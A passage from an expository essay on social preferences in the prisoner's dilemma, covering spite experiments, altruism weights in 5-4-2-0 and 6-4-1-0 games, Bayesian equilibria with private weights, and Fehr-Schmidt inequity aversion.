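This is 67% for a selfish player, 81% at w = −1/8 and 100% at w = −1/4.

If both players cooperate with exactly this probability, they are in a mixed equilibrium, where more spite means more cooperation. Their average material payoff rises from 2.67 at w = 0 to 3.16 at w = −1/8. Milchtaich finds a similar effect in an example where two firms choose how much to produce. In one equilibrium, both produce so much that profits are low, and a little mutual spite would raise the profits of both. This equilibrium and the mixed one are both unstable, so neither is a good reason to expect spite to help. A prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium at negative weights.

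Spite can create a dilemma even where selfish players have no conflict. Suppose each player can press a button that pays them 50 cents and pays the other $3. Selfish players both press it and get $3.50 each. At w = −1/2, pressing is worth 0.50 − 1.50 = −1, so neither player presses and both get nothing, although both would prefer the outcome where both press.

### Why defection does not reveal spite

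Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, gave Slovak students a prisoner's dilemma in which each player started with €8 and could take €4 from the other to gain €2. Anyone who puts a weight below 1/2 on the other player's payoff should take the money, whether they are mildly altruistic, selfish or spiteful. Changing the amounts would move this threshold, but it can't go below zero, because defecting always raises a player's own payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. Selfish and spiteful players should therefore both defect, so we can't tell them apart by their one-shot choices in such games.

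To distinguish spite from selfishness, an experimenter has to charge players for harming each other. If a player with negative w pays c to destroy d of the other's money, their weighted payoff changes by |w|d − c. A selfish player never pays, and a spiteful one pays if |w| is more than c/d. Economists call one such task the joy-of-destruction game. If destruction is free, a selfish player is indifferent to it, so destroying the money is weaker evidence of spite.

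Bauer and colleagues gave the 795 students this task as well. Each of two anonymous players had €10 and could pay €0.50 to destroy €5 of the other's money. The students also said what they would do if they knew the other player had left their money alone. Destroying money in that case can't be retaliation, and it creates inequality. When deciding alone, 4% still chose to destroy the other player's money. The rate rose to 13% when each student was one of three anonymous group members and a random draw decided whose choice counted, which made it unclear who was responsible. It fell to 2% when groups discussed and decided together.

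Joint discussion had the opposite effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection against a cooperator rose from 46% among the anonymous group members to 55% among groups that decided together. Discussion apparently made the groups more selfish and less spiteful, which can't be inferred from the prisoner's dilemma results alone.

### How common is spite?

In a second experiment, with 4,243 Slovak adults, Bauer and colleagues let each player pay €0.20 to destroy €1. Against someone who had not destroyed anything, 13% of those deciding alone paid to destroy, as did 21% of those in anonymous groups. The researchers suspected that the task might exaggerate spite because players could only do harm or nothing. Destruction was generally lower in a new sample of adults who could also pay to help a passive recipient.

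*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) offered 346 online workers the same three options. After earning points worth real money, participants could spend up to 10 of them to raise or lower a partner's score by 3 points per point spent. The researchers had invented the partner, who could not respond. Only 8.4% of participants lowered the partner's score, while 25.1% left it unchanged and 66.5% raised it.

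Even 8.4% may be too high. Of the 29 people in that group, 16 later answered a question about what they had done, and only 9 of those correctly said that they had lowered the score. The other 7 may have been confused or embarrassed. But the figure could also be too low, because the first part of the experiment resembled a trust game and the instructions used the word "partner", both of which could have encouraged generosity.

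These three results correspond to different degrees of spite:

| Participants | Price of harm | Harming pays if w is below | Share who harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students deciding alone (Bauer and colleagues) | €0.50 to destroy €5 | −1/10 | 4% |
| Adults deciding alone (Bauer and colleagues) | €0.20 to destroy €1 | −1/5 | 13% |
| Online workers (Watson and colleagues) | 1 point to destroy 3 | −1/3 | 8% |

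The share does not fall as the required spite increases, as it should if the participants were alike, so differences between the samples and tasks must matter more than the required spite. A fixed weight also fails to explain how much people spent in the online experiment. Someone with a weight above 1/3 should have spent all 10 points on helping, and someone below −1/3 all 10 on harming. Average spending on helping minus harming would then have been about 5.8 points, but it was 2.8.

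Many other experiments report more destruction, partly because they allow for other motives. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the joy-of-destruction experiments. In a one-shot version by Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, players could pay a fifth of the damage they caused to destroy the other player's money. 10% did so when the victim would know who was responsible, and 25.8% did when the loss might also have been due to chance. But 85.7% of the destroyers in the first case and 56.3% in the second expected the other player to destroy their money. Destroying the other's money couldn't protect their own, so these players may have been retaliating in advance rather than acting on a fixed dislike of the other's gain.

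In "first-strike" games, attacking protects the attacker by disabling the other player. Abbink and Thomas de Haan found that 77.8% attacked when both players could, and nobody did when only one could. In another one-round experiment, about half attacked when both could, and 4% did when only one could. Fear explains most of these attacks, and a selfish player might also attack if afraid enough.

Jeon and Mago argue that some people nevertheless enjoy causing harm. They cite other experiments that found destruction rates of 11% and 15.5% when the victim could not strike back. The 11% comes from a game in which destruction was free, so it could include selfish people who did not care either way. Bauer and colleagues' participants provide better evidence, because they paid to harm someone they knew had not harmed them.

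Hardship may also make spite more common. Among livestock herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23.3% of those from areas with better grazing. Among herders who did not expect to lose money themselves, the rates were 22% and 7%.

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases. The studies include feuds, unequal starting payoffs and free destruction, so this figure doesn't estimate how many people are spiteful. The rate ranged from 14% in social dilemmas where players could punish their punishers to 60% in games designed to produce vendettas. In joy-of-destruction and similar games, people destroyed less often when they had to pay for it. Watson and colleagues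 had suspected that journals' preference for striking results inflated the published rates, but Karakostas and colleagues found no sign of this. They did find that people destroy more often when asked to decide in advance how to respond to each thing the other player might do. Bauer and colleagues used this method, so their 4% and 13% may be somewhat high.

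## An altruist meets a selfish or less altruistic player

Suppose the players' weights differ and each player knows both weights. The two thresholds depend only on the material payoffs, so a player's best response depends on their own weight and on what the other player does. The other player's weight matters only because it affects that player's action.

In the 5-4-2-0 game, players with a weight below 1/4 always defect, players with a weight above 2/3 always cooperate, and players in between match the other's choice. These are the material payoffs in equilibrium, with Row's first:

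| | Column below 1/4 | Column from 1/4 to 2/3 | Column above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row below 1/4** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **Row from 1/4 to 2/3** | 2, 2 | 4, 4 or 2, 2 (or mixed) | 4, 4 |
| **Row above 2/3** | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

A player with a weight of 1/2 who meets a selfish player knows that the other will defect. Cooperating would lower the altruist's payoff by 2 and raise the other player's by 3, which the altruist values at only 1.5. The altruist therefore defects, and both get 2. A player with a weight of 0.8 values the same gain of 3 at 2.4, so they cooperate and get 0 while the selfish player gets 5. This player is materially worse off than if they had defected, but they prefer cooperating because it gives them a weighted payoff of 4 instead of 3.6.

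If a player with a weight of 1/2 meets one with a weight of 0.8, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The more altruistic player cooperates whatever the other does, so the other cooperates too. Two players with a weight of 1/2 could also both defect in equilibrium, so replacing one of them with a very altruistic player solves their coordination problem.

In the 6-4-1-0 game, players below 1/5 always defect, players above 1/2 always cooperate, and players in between do the opposite of the other:

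| | Column below 1/5 | Column from 1/5 to 1/2 | Column above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row below 1/5** | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Row from 1/5 to 1/2** | 0, 6 | 6, 0 or 0, 6 (or mixed) | 6, 0 |
| **Row above 1/2** | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 4, 4 |

Here a player with a weight of 1/3 cooperates with a selfish player and gets 0, while the selfish player gets 6. The same player defects against someone with a weight of 0.8 and gets 6, while the other gets 0. Both players cooperate only if both have weights above 1/2.

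A spiteful partner defects just as a selfish one does, so the material payoffs in both games are the same with either.

### Why moderate altruists are safe in one game and exposed in the other

Selfish players always defect, so an altruist cooperates with them only if the altruist's concern for the other player exceeds the threshold against a defector, which is 2/3 in the 5-4-2-0 game and 1/5 in the 6-4-1-0 game.

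When fear exceeds temptation, players with weights between the two thresholds can cooperate with each other without being open to exploitation. When temptation exceeds fear, no player can do this, because anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator will also cooperate with a defector. The same is true in the donation game, because it has a single threshold. If b = 3 and c = 1, any player with a weight above 1/3 gets −1 against a selfish player, who gets 3.

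The moderate altruist in the 5-4-2-0 game defects because cooperating would mean giving up too much for the good it would do the selfish player, not to punish them. In Hill and colleagues' dilemma, cooperating with a defector lowers the cooperator's payoff by 19 and raises the defector's by 2, so even a player who cares about the other as much as themselves defects against a selfish one, and both get 20.

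### Unequal weights between the thresholds

If both weights lie between the thresholds, the pure equilibria are the same as for equal weights, but the difference in weights can help players choose between them. Suppose two players in the 6-4-1-0 game have weights of 0.25 and 0.4, and each starts by treating the other as equally likely to cooperate or defect. A player with this belief prefers to cooperate if their weight is above 1/3, so the more altruistic player cooperates and gets 0, while the other defects. This is an equilibrium, so neither regrets their choice.

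In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability of cooperating has to make the other indifferent, so it depends on the other's weight. This has odd results:

| Game | Weight | Probability of cooperating | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-4-2-0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3.83 |
| 5-4-2-0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1.75 |
| 6-4-1-0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.40 |
| 6-4-1-0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3.20 |

In the 6-4-1-0 game, the less altruistic player cooperates more often and earns less. As with equal weights, both equilibria are unstable when the two players adjust separately.

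In the 6-4-1-0 game, defecting is dominant for a selfish player, who gets 6 by defecting on an altruist whose weight is 0.8 and 4 by cooperating. Hashidate concludes that cooperation requires the opponent's altruism to reach a threshold, which extends the dependence on the other player's weight to players outside the range. That rule wrongly predicts that the selfish player would cooperate with this altruist.

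### Does it pay to be known as an altruist?

If a player's weight is known, it can change what the other player does. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a player with a weight of 1/2 defects against a selfish player, who gets 2, and cooperates with a player whose weight is 0.8, who gets 4. In the 6-4-1-0 game, a player with a weight of 1/3 cooperates with the selfish player, who gets 6, and defects against the player with a weight of 0.8, who gets 0. Being known as an altruist therefore gets a player more in the first game and less in the second.

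Economists have studied this question with evolutionary models in which people act on their preferences, but the preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that whether selection favours altruism or selfishness depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. The two example games fit this pattern.

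Suppose people in a population meet at random to play the 5-4-2-0 game, know each other's weights, and cooperate whenever mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If almost everyone is selfish, a few players with a weight of 1/2 will spread, because they get 2 against selfish players, as selfish players do, and 4 against each other. Once they are common, a rare selfish player gets 2 while they get 4, so selfish players cannot return directly.

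Selfishness can return indirectly. In a population without selfish players, those with a weight of 0.8 also get 4 each, so their share can drift upwards. If that share is h, a selfish newcomer averages 2 + 3h, which exceeds 4 when h is above 2/3. Selfish players then spread by exploiting the most altruistic. As they spread, players with a weight of 0.8 become rarer relative to those with a weight of 1/2, and eventually the selfish players decline again.

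Something like this may explain the simulations in *Cooperative prisoners and aggressive chickens* (Possajennikov, 2002). When players knew each other's preferences, they often came to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma through "reciprocal" preferences, which favour answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. *Cooperation and Competition*, a later account of the simulations, describes this cooperation as temporary.

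In the 6-4-1-0 game, a selfish player gets at least as much as an altruist would against every kind of partner, so selection favours selfishness over any positive weight that changes behaviour. *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (Possajennikov, 2004) proves that when players know each other's preferences, only efficient symmetric play can be stable, which rules out mutual defection. The two results are consistent because the 2004 result also covers preferences that no fixed weight can represent. When temptation exceeds fear, as in this game, one such preference is wanting to match the other player's choice. Players with that preference could invade a selfish population, because they would get 1 against selfish players and 4 with each other.

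*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises a different problem. Altruism may succeed in such models because they assume that players always respond optimally to their preferences, when players might instead commit to an action. This matters less in a game with two actions. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a selfish player already behaves like someone committed to defecting, and a player with a weight of 0.8 behaves like someone committed to cooperating.

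All of this depends on players recognising each other's weights. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a selfish player who could pass for an altruist would get 5 instead of 2 against a player with a weight of 1/2. When players don't know each other's preferences, Possajennikov (2004) finds that only Nash equilibria of the material game can be stable, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

Known altruism is more valuable if people can choose their partners. In the 6-4-1-0 game, players with a weight of 0.8 do best with each other, because their weighted payoff is 7.2 when both cooperate and 4.8 when the other player defects. If they pair off, they each get 4. Players with a weight of 1/3 are then left to pair with each other and average 2.75 by mixing, while selfish pairs get 1 each. More altruistic players therefore earn more, which reverses the ranking under random meeting.

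### Caring about the other's utility

The weight w applies to the other player's material payoff. But if Row is altruistic because Row wants Column to be happy, perhaps Row should care about everything that makes Column happy, including how Column feels about Row. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison 2011) models this by making each player's utility depend on their own payoff and the other player's utility.

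Let x and y be Row's and Column's material payoffs, u and v their utilities, and w₁ and w₂ their weights. Then

u = x + w₁v
v = y + w₂u.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

u = x + w₁y + w₁w₂u
u = (x + w₁y)/(1 − w₁w₂).

The numerator is Row's ordinary weighted payoff. As long as the product of the weights is below 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so it scales Row's utility without changing Row's choices. Row therefore acts as if w₁ applied to Column's material payoff.

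For example, let Row's weight be 0.8 and Column's 1/2 in the 5-4-2-0 game. The denominator is 0.6. If both cooperate, Row's utility is 7.2/0.6 = 12 and Column's is 6/0.6 = 10. These are higher than the weighted payoffs of 7.2 and 6 because each player is pleased by the other's pleasure. If Row defects while Column cooperates, Row's utility is only 5/0.6, or about 8.3, so Row still prefers to cooperate.

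If the product of the two weights is above 1, the equations give results that don't make sense. In Jamison's example, two players each get a payoff of 1 and put a weight of 2 on the other's utility. The equations give both a utility of −1, although each should be very happy. If the players instead keep revising their utilities in response to each other's, the utilities grow without limit. Jamison avoids this by requiring weights between −1 and 1.

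Jamison nevertheless concludes that it takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish player than with an altruistic one. Jamison's example is a dilemma with T = 3, R = 0, P = −6 and S = −9, where both thresholds are 1/3. Jamison argues that defecting hurts an altruistic partner less, because the partner takes some comfort in the defector's gain.

This conclusion results from how Jamison scales utility. Players put weights on their own payoff and the other's utility, and in these examples the two weights add up to 1. A selfish player puts a weight of 1 on their own payoff, while Jamison's altruist puts 1/2 on each. Losing a dollar therefore lowers the altruist's utility by half as much as the selfish player's, before counting any comfort from the other player's utility. On this scale, a player needs a weight of at least 1/4 on the other's utility to cooperate with the selfish player, and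 at least 0.4 to cooperate with the altruist. If everyone's own payoff has a weight of 1, the required weight is 1/3 in both cases.

An altruistic Column takes comfort in Row's defection only if defecting leaves Row happier overall, after Row has taken Column's loss into account. That comfort can therefore add to a gain that Row would have had anyway, but it can't turn a loss into a gain.

### Does cooperation need two altruists?

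In the same dilemma, when Jamison's altruist meets a selfish player, the only equilibrium is for the altruist to cooperate and the selfish player to defect. Jamison uses this result to reject the claim in Rotemberg's *Human Relations in the Workplace* (1994) that either player cooperates "only when both individuals feel altruistic toward each other".

Jamison is right for players with given weights. The argument doesn't depend on whether the altruist cares about the other player's utility or their material payoff, because the two are the same for a selfish player. The altruist in this example therefore has an ordinary weight of 1, well above the threshold of 1/3. The 5-4-2-0 and 6-4-1-0 games are also counterexamples.

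However, *Altruism and Career Concerns* (Shchetinin, 2009) describes Rotemberg's model as one in which two people first choose how altruistic to be towards each other and then play a prisoner's dilemma. If they choose their weights based on the material payoffs they will get, the claim holds in both example games. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a player with a weight of 0.8 facing a selfish one would do better to become selfish too, getting 2 instead of 0. Two players with a weight of 1/2 who expect each other to cooperate have no reason to change, because a player who became selfish would get 2 instead of 4. In the 6-4-1-0 game, both would choose to be selfish, and neither would cooperate.

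## When players do not know each other's weights

Two altruists may fail to cooperate because neither knows that the other is an altruist. Strangers usually have to guess each other's weights. A player's guess affects what they expect the other to do, and the other's choice also depends on a guess about the player.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) described the infinite regress that arises when players do not know each other's payoffs. Row's choice depends on what Row believes about Column's payoffs, on what Row thinks Column believes about Row's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided the regress by supposing that a lottery first assigns each player's payoffs. Both players know the odds, but each sees only their own draw. In the weighted game, the lottery assigns each player's weight, w.

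A strategy now gives an action for every weight a player might draw, such as "cooperate if my weight is above 1/2, and otherwise defect". Column's strategy and the odds of drawing each weight determine q, the probability that Column cooperates, which is all Row needs to know about Column. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player's action at every weight is a best response to the probability of cooperation that the other player's strategy actually produces.

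*Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988) is an early application of this method to cases where players do not know exactly how altruistic the others are. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) also treats each player's weight as private and the distribution of weights as common knowledge.

### Altruists among selfish players

Suppose a share p of a population has a weight of 1/2 and everyone else is selfish. People meet at random to play the 5-4-2-0 game. They know p but can't tell who is an altruist. The selfish players defect, and an altruist should cooperate if the other player cooperates with probability at least 1/3. If all the altruists cooperate, that probability is p, so their cooperation is an equilibrium only if p is at least 1/3. At p = 0.4, an altruist's weighted payoff is 3.9 from cooperating and 3.8 from defecting, while at p = 0.2 the payoffs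 are 3.2 and 3.4.

Universal defection is an equilibrium at every p, because an altruist who expects no cooperation prefers to defect. When p is above 1/3, there is also a third equilibrium, in which each altruist cooperates with probability 1/(3p). The overall cooperation rate is then 1/3, which makes altruists indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This equilibrium is unstable, like the mixed equilibrium between two known altruists.

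Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, found the same three equilibria using a warm glow instead of a weight. With their payoffs of T = 1000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0, an altruist whose warm glow is worth 300 cooperates if the other player cooperates with probability at least 1/3. They show that altruists and selfish players both prefer the equilibria with more cooperation. The same is true in the weighted game, although the altruists' material payoffs can fall. At p = 0.4, cooperating altruists receive only 1.6 each, compared with 2 under universal defection, while selfish players receive 3.2. The altruists still prefer this equilibrium because they value what the others gain.

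If half the population are altruists and weights are known, the altruists can cooperate with each other and defect against selfish players. They then average 3, while the selfish players get 2. If weights are private and the altruists cooperate with everyone, the altruists average 2 and the selfish players 3.5. If only a fifth of the population are altruists, private weights hurt them instead by preventing them from cooperating even with each other.

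In the 6-4-1-0 game, suppose that the altruists have a weight of 1/3. They want to cooperate if the other player is less than 1/2 likely to cooperate, and to defect if cooperation is more likely than that. When p is below 1/2, all the altruists cooperate and the overall rate is p. When p is above 1/2, they can't all cooperate, because each would then prefer to defect. In the symmetric equilibrium, each cooperates with probability 1/(2p), so the overall rate stays at 1/2 however many altruists there are:

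| Share of altruists | Cooperation in the 5-4-2-0 game (w = 1/2) | Cooperation in the 6-4-1-0 game (w = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 0%, 33% or 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 0%, 33% or 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 0%, 33% or 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 0%, 33% or 100% | 50% |

Assigning roles would not raise the limit in the 6-4-1-0 game. If everyone knows that altruists cooperate as row players and defect as column players, the average cooperation rate is p/2.

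### The cutoff

Real populations contain more than two weights. To find out who cooperates, take a player with weight w who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating instead of defecting changes the player's weighted payoff by w(R − S) − (T − R) against a cooperator and by w(T − P) − (P − S) against a defector. The player should cooperate if the average change is at least zero:

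q[w(R − S) − (T − R)] + (1 − q)[w(T − P) − (P − S)] ≥ 0.

Moving the terms without w to the right gives

w[q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)] ≥ q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

The right side is what the player expects to give up by cooperating, and the bracket on the left is what the other player can expect to gain. Now let K = (T − R) − (P − S), which is temptation minus fear. Since R − S equals T − P − K, the condition becomes

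w ≥ (P − S + qK)/(T − P − qK).

Hashidate derives this cutoff. It equals the threshold for a known defector when q = 0 and the threshold for a known cooperator when q = 1. The cutoff rises with q when K is positive (strategic substitutes), falls with q when K is negative (strategic complements), and stays at c/b in the donation game, where K is 0.

Selfish and spiteful players defect at every q, so an altruist needs to know their combined share of the population, but not how many of them are spiteful.

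Raising R reduces what a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator and increases what the other player gains, so it lowers the cutoff at every q above 0. Raising P raises the cutoff at every q below 1. Raising T can again raise or lower the cutoff. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a small increase in T raises the cutoff for players who think the probability of cooperation is above 1/3 and lowers it for those who think it is below 1/3.

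Players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent between their actions, so it is hard to see why they would choose exactly the right probabilities. Private weights also offer an explanation for this. Suppose that weights in the 6-4-1-0 game fall between 0.30 and 0.37, with every value about equally likely. A player whose opponent cooperates with probability q will cooperate if their own weight is above (1 + q)/(5 − q), which is 1/3 when q is 1/2. About half the players have weights above 1/3 and cooperate, and the rest defect. Almost nobody is indifferent, yet each player faces an opponent who cooperates about half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium for a known weight of 1/3.

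### One equilibrium or several

Each value of q determines a cutoff. The response curve gives the share of players whose weights are above that cutoff, as a function of q. A symmetric equilibrium is a value of q at which this share equals q.

Hashidate first takes a dilemma with T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and makes every weight between 1/9 and 1 equally likely. The cutoff is (1 + 4q)/(9 − 4q), and the response curve is

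9(1 − q)/(9 − 4q).

The share of players who choose to cooperate falls as q, the share they expect to cooperate, rises. The two shares are therefore equal at only one value, about 0.573. In this equilibrium, players with weights above 0.49 cooperate. They receive 2.86 on average, while defectors receive 6.16.

Players might not find this equilibrium by adjusting to each other. Hashidate reports that repeated best responses alternate between about 50% and 64% cooperation. Applying this response curve twice always returns the starting value, so every starting point except the equilibrium leads to a cycle. For example, if everyone expects defection, everyone cooperates, and if everyone then expects cooperation, everyone defects. Players who moved only halfway towards their best response each time would settle near 57% cooperation.

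The same property means that the equilibrium is unique only if both players use the same strategy. If they have distinct roles, there is also an equilibrium in which Row cooperates at every weight and Column defects at every weight, as in Chicken. Many other equilibria lie between this one and the symmetric one.

Hashidate's second dilemma has T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, with every weight between 1/3 and 1 equally likely. Fear now exceeds temptation. The cutoff is (2 − q)/(2 + q), and the response curve is

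3q/(2 + q).

It equals q when q is 0 and when q is 1, so universal defection and universal cooperation are both equilibria. The payoffs and the distribution of weights are the same in each, and only the players' expectations differ.

But universal defection is unstable here. The slope of the response curve is 6/(2 + q)², which is 3/2 at q = 0. If players expect 1% of others to cooperate, about 1.5% will, and if they then expect 1.5%, about 2.2% will. Each round multiplies the odds of cooperation by 1.5, so more than half the players cooperate after 12 rounds. Universal cooperation recovers from small disturbances because the slope at q = 1 is only 2/3. The example therefore gives little reason to expect lasting defection in a population that learns from experience, although defection could persist among people who play only once and are certain that no one will cooperate.

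Hashidate considers only weights between the two thresholds, so no player in the model is selfish or cooperates unconditionally. When fear exceeds temptation, this restriction is enough to make universal defection and universal cooperation both equilibria. Players who know each other's weights in this range have the same two equilibria, so the result doesn't depend on private information.

A wider range of weights can leave only one equilibrium. In the second dilemma, suppose that every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A third of players have weights below 1/3 and always defect. If all the others cooperated, q would be 2/3 and the cutoff would be 1/2, so only half of players would want to cooperate. At q = 1/2 the cutoff is 0.6, and only 40% would. Repeating this step lowers the share to 1/3, then 2/7, and on towards zero. Universal defection is the only equilibrium, although two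 thirds of players would cooperate with someone they knew would cooperate.

Baliga and Sjostrom found an extreme version of this effect in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their model, a state that does not want an arms race will still acquire weapons if it believes the other state will. If each thinks there is any chance, however small, that the other would arm regardless, both are certain to arm in the only equilibrium. How far cooperation falls in the weighted game depends on the distribution of weights. If every weight between 0.2 and 1 is equally likely in Hashidate's second dilemma, a sixth of players always defect, and cooperation falls to 50% in the equilibrium where everyone would otherwise cooperate.

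Unconditional cooperators have the opposite effect. In the 5-4-2-0 game, with every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely, a third of players have weights above 2/3 and cooperate whatever they expect the other player to do, so universal defection is impossible. The response curve is (1 + 2q)/(3 + q), and the only equilibrium has about 62% cooperating. With the same weights, the 6-4-1-0 game also has only one equilibrium, even if the players have distinct roles, and about 63% cooperate. The two games have very different equilibria when both players are known to have the same moderate weight, but almost the same equilibrium in this mixed population. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) likewise gives conditions under which uncertainty about payoffs leaves a single equilibrium in both the stag hunt and Chicken.

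### Mistaken and uncertain beliefs

So far the players have known the true distribution of weights, but two strangers may disagree about how generous people are, and either could be wrong. Hashidate requires only that players respond optimally to their own beliefs, so cooperation can be common even where altruism is weak or rare.

Suppose that 20% of a population playing the 5-4-2-0 game are altruists with a weight of 1/2, but the altruists believe the figure is 40% and expect one another to cooperate. They cooperate and receive 0.8 on average, when they could have received 2.6 by defecting. They would prefer to defect if they knew the true figure, but they may not discover their mistake from a single game. In the 6-4-1-0 game, optimism instead discourages cooperation, and altruists with a weight of 1/3 will all defect if they expect 60% of others to cooperate.

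Players may also doubt their own beliefs. Hashidate models this by having a player start with a best guess about the distribution of weights, then shift probability toward less altruistic opponents. A parameter θ measures the player's confidence, and a lower θ means a more pessimistic belief. In the dilemma with T = 10, a fully confident player thinks there is a 64% chance that the other's weight is above 3/7, the cutoff for someone who thinks their opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. This probability falls to 57% at θ = 20, 36% at θ = 5 and 1% at θ = 1. It equals 50% at a θ of about 10.3, and Hashidate concludes that below this level doubt can prevent cooperation that the original belief would support. Such a level exists only if the original belief gives at least a 50% chance of a weight above the cutoff.

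This conclusion doesn't follow for that dilemma. Hashidate reaches it through a simplification that treats a more altruistic opponent as a reason to cooperate, and acknowledges that this omits the opponent's equilibrium response. Because temptation exceeds fear in that game, a player who expects less cooperation has more reason to cooperate. If doubt lowers the expected cooperation rate from 57% to 40%, the cutoff falls from 0.49 to 0.35. Doubt does undermine cooperation when fear exceeds temptation. In the 5-4-2-0 game, an altruist with a weight of 1/2 who expects 40% cooperation will defect if doubt lowers that expectation below a third. Eichberger and Kelsey, in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, also find that this kind of uncertainty has opposite effects for complements and substitutes, and that it may reduce free-riding on a public good.

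Hashidate proposes testing the role of confidence by comparing people who are equally altruistic and hold the same belief about their partner's generosity, but differ in how sure they are of it. Hashidate predicts that the more confident people will cooperate more often. The cutoff implies that they should cooperate more often in games like 5-4-2-0 but less often in games like 6-4-1-0, so an experiment would need to include both kinds of game.

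## Weights that depend on who is ahead or who has been kind

So far, each player has had one fixed weight. But a person may want to help those who have less than they do and resent those who have more, or may repay kindness and harm in kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a person has one weight against a cooperator and a different one against a defector. They cooperate against either opponent if their weight for that opponent reaches the corresponding threshold.

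A weight that depends on the other player's choice allows behaviour that a fixed weight rules out. In the 6-4-1-0 game, a player with a weight of 0.6 against cooperators and 0 against defectors matches the other's choice, which no fixed weight leads a player to do.

### Disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the one who gets less. With two players, the formula is

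utility = own payoff − α × (the other's lead) − β × (own lead).

A player's lead is the amount by which their material payoff exceeds the other player's, or zero if they are behind. The parameters satisfy 0 ≤ β < 1 and α ≥ β. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

For a player who is ahead, the formula becomes (1 − β) × own + β × other, equivalent to a weight of β/(1 − β). For a player who is behind, it becomes (1 + α) × own − α × other, equivalent to a weight of −α/(1 + α). The same person is therefore altruistic when ahead and spiteful when behind. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5.

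In the prisoner's dilemma, the players are level if they choose the same action. If only one defects, the defector leads by T − S. The row player's utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S − α(T − S) |
| **Defect** | T − β(T − S) | P |

Cooperating is a best response to cooperation when

R ≥ T − β(T − S)
β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

This threshold is 1/5 in the 5-4-2-0 game and 1/3 in the 6-4-1-0 game. These convert to weights of 1/4 and 1/2, the same as the thresholds for a fixed weight.

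Against a defector, cooperating gives S − α(T − S), which is at most S, while defecting gives P, which is larger than S. No value of α or β makes cooperating worthwhile, so mutual defection is always an equilibrium. The game never becomes Chicken, because one player cooperating while the other defects is never an equilibrium. If both players' β reaches the threshold, they are in an assurance game, regardless of whether fear or temptation is larger. If only one player's β reaches it, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

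Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but leave these people out of their model because including them would hardly change the results. In this game, such people always defect, as selfish players do.

### How sure an inequity-averse player has to be

Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is better than defecting by β(T − S) − (T − R) against a cooperator and worse by P − S + α(T − S) against a defector. A player whose β is above the threshold should therefore cooperate if

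q ≥ (P − S + α(T − S)) / ((α + β)(T − S) + (P − S) − (T − R)).

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, a player must be at least 78% sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating in the 5-4-2-0 game, and 81% sure in the 6-4-1-0 game. If α rises to 4, these thresholds rise to 92% and 94%. A player with a fixed weight of 1.5, which is the weight β = 0.6 implies for a player who is ahead, would cooperate in both games whatever they expected the other to do.

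For an inequity-averse player, cooperating is always worthwhile only above 50% confidence that the other player will cooperate. Because α is at least as large as β, the player loses more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by cooperating with a cooperator. Cooperation is therefore never the safer choice for an inequity-averse player, but in the 5-4-2-0 game it is the safer choice for an altruist with a fixed weight above 3/7.

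Fehr and Schmidt estimate how common different values of α and β are from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder accepts any share of at least α/(1 + 2α), so responders who demand more have a higher α. From the rejections, Fehr and Schmidt put α at 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%. From the offers, they infer that β is below 0.235 for 30% of people, between 0.235 and 0.5 for 30%, and above 0.5 for 40%. They set β at 0.6 for this last group. For some calculations, they also assume that the people with the highest α have the highest β.

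On these figures, 70% of people would cooperate in the 5-4-2-0 game with someone they knew would cooperate. If players knew each other's values, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium for about half of all pairs. But strangers who know only the distribution would all defect, in this game and in every other prisoner's dilemma. The required confidence is always more than α/(α + β), which leads to this result in four steps:

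- The 30% who are selfish defect, so at most 70% cooperate.
- Players with α = 4 need more than 87%, so they defect, leaving at most 60%.
- Players with α = 1 need more than 62.5%, so they defect, leaving at most 30%.
- Players with α = 0.5 need more than 50%, so they defect too.

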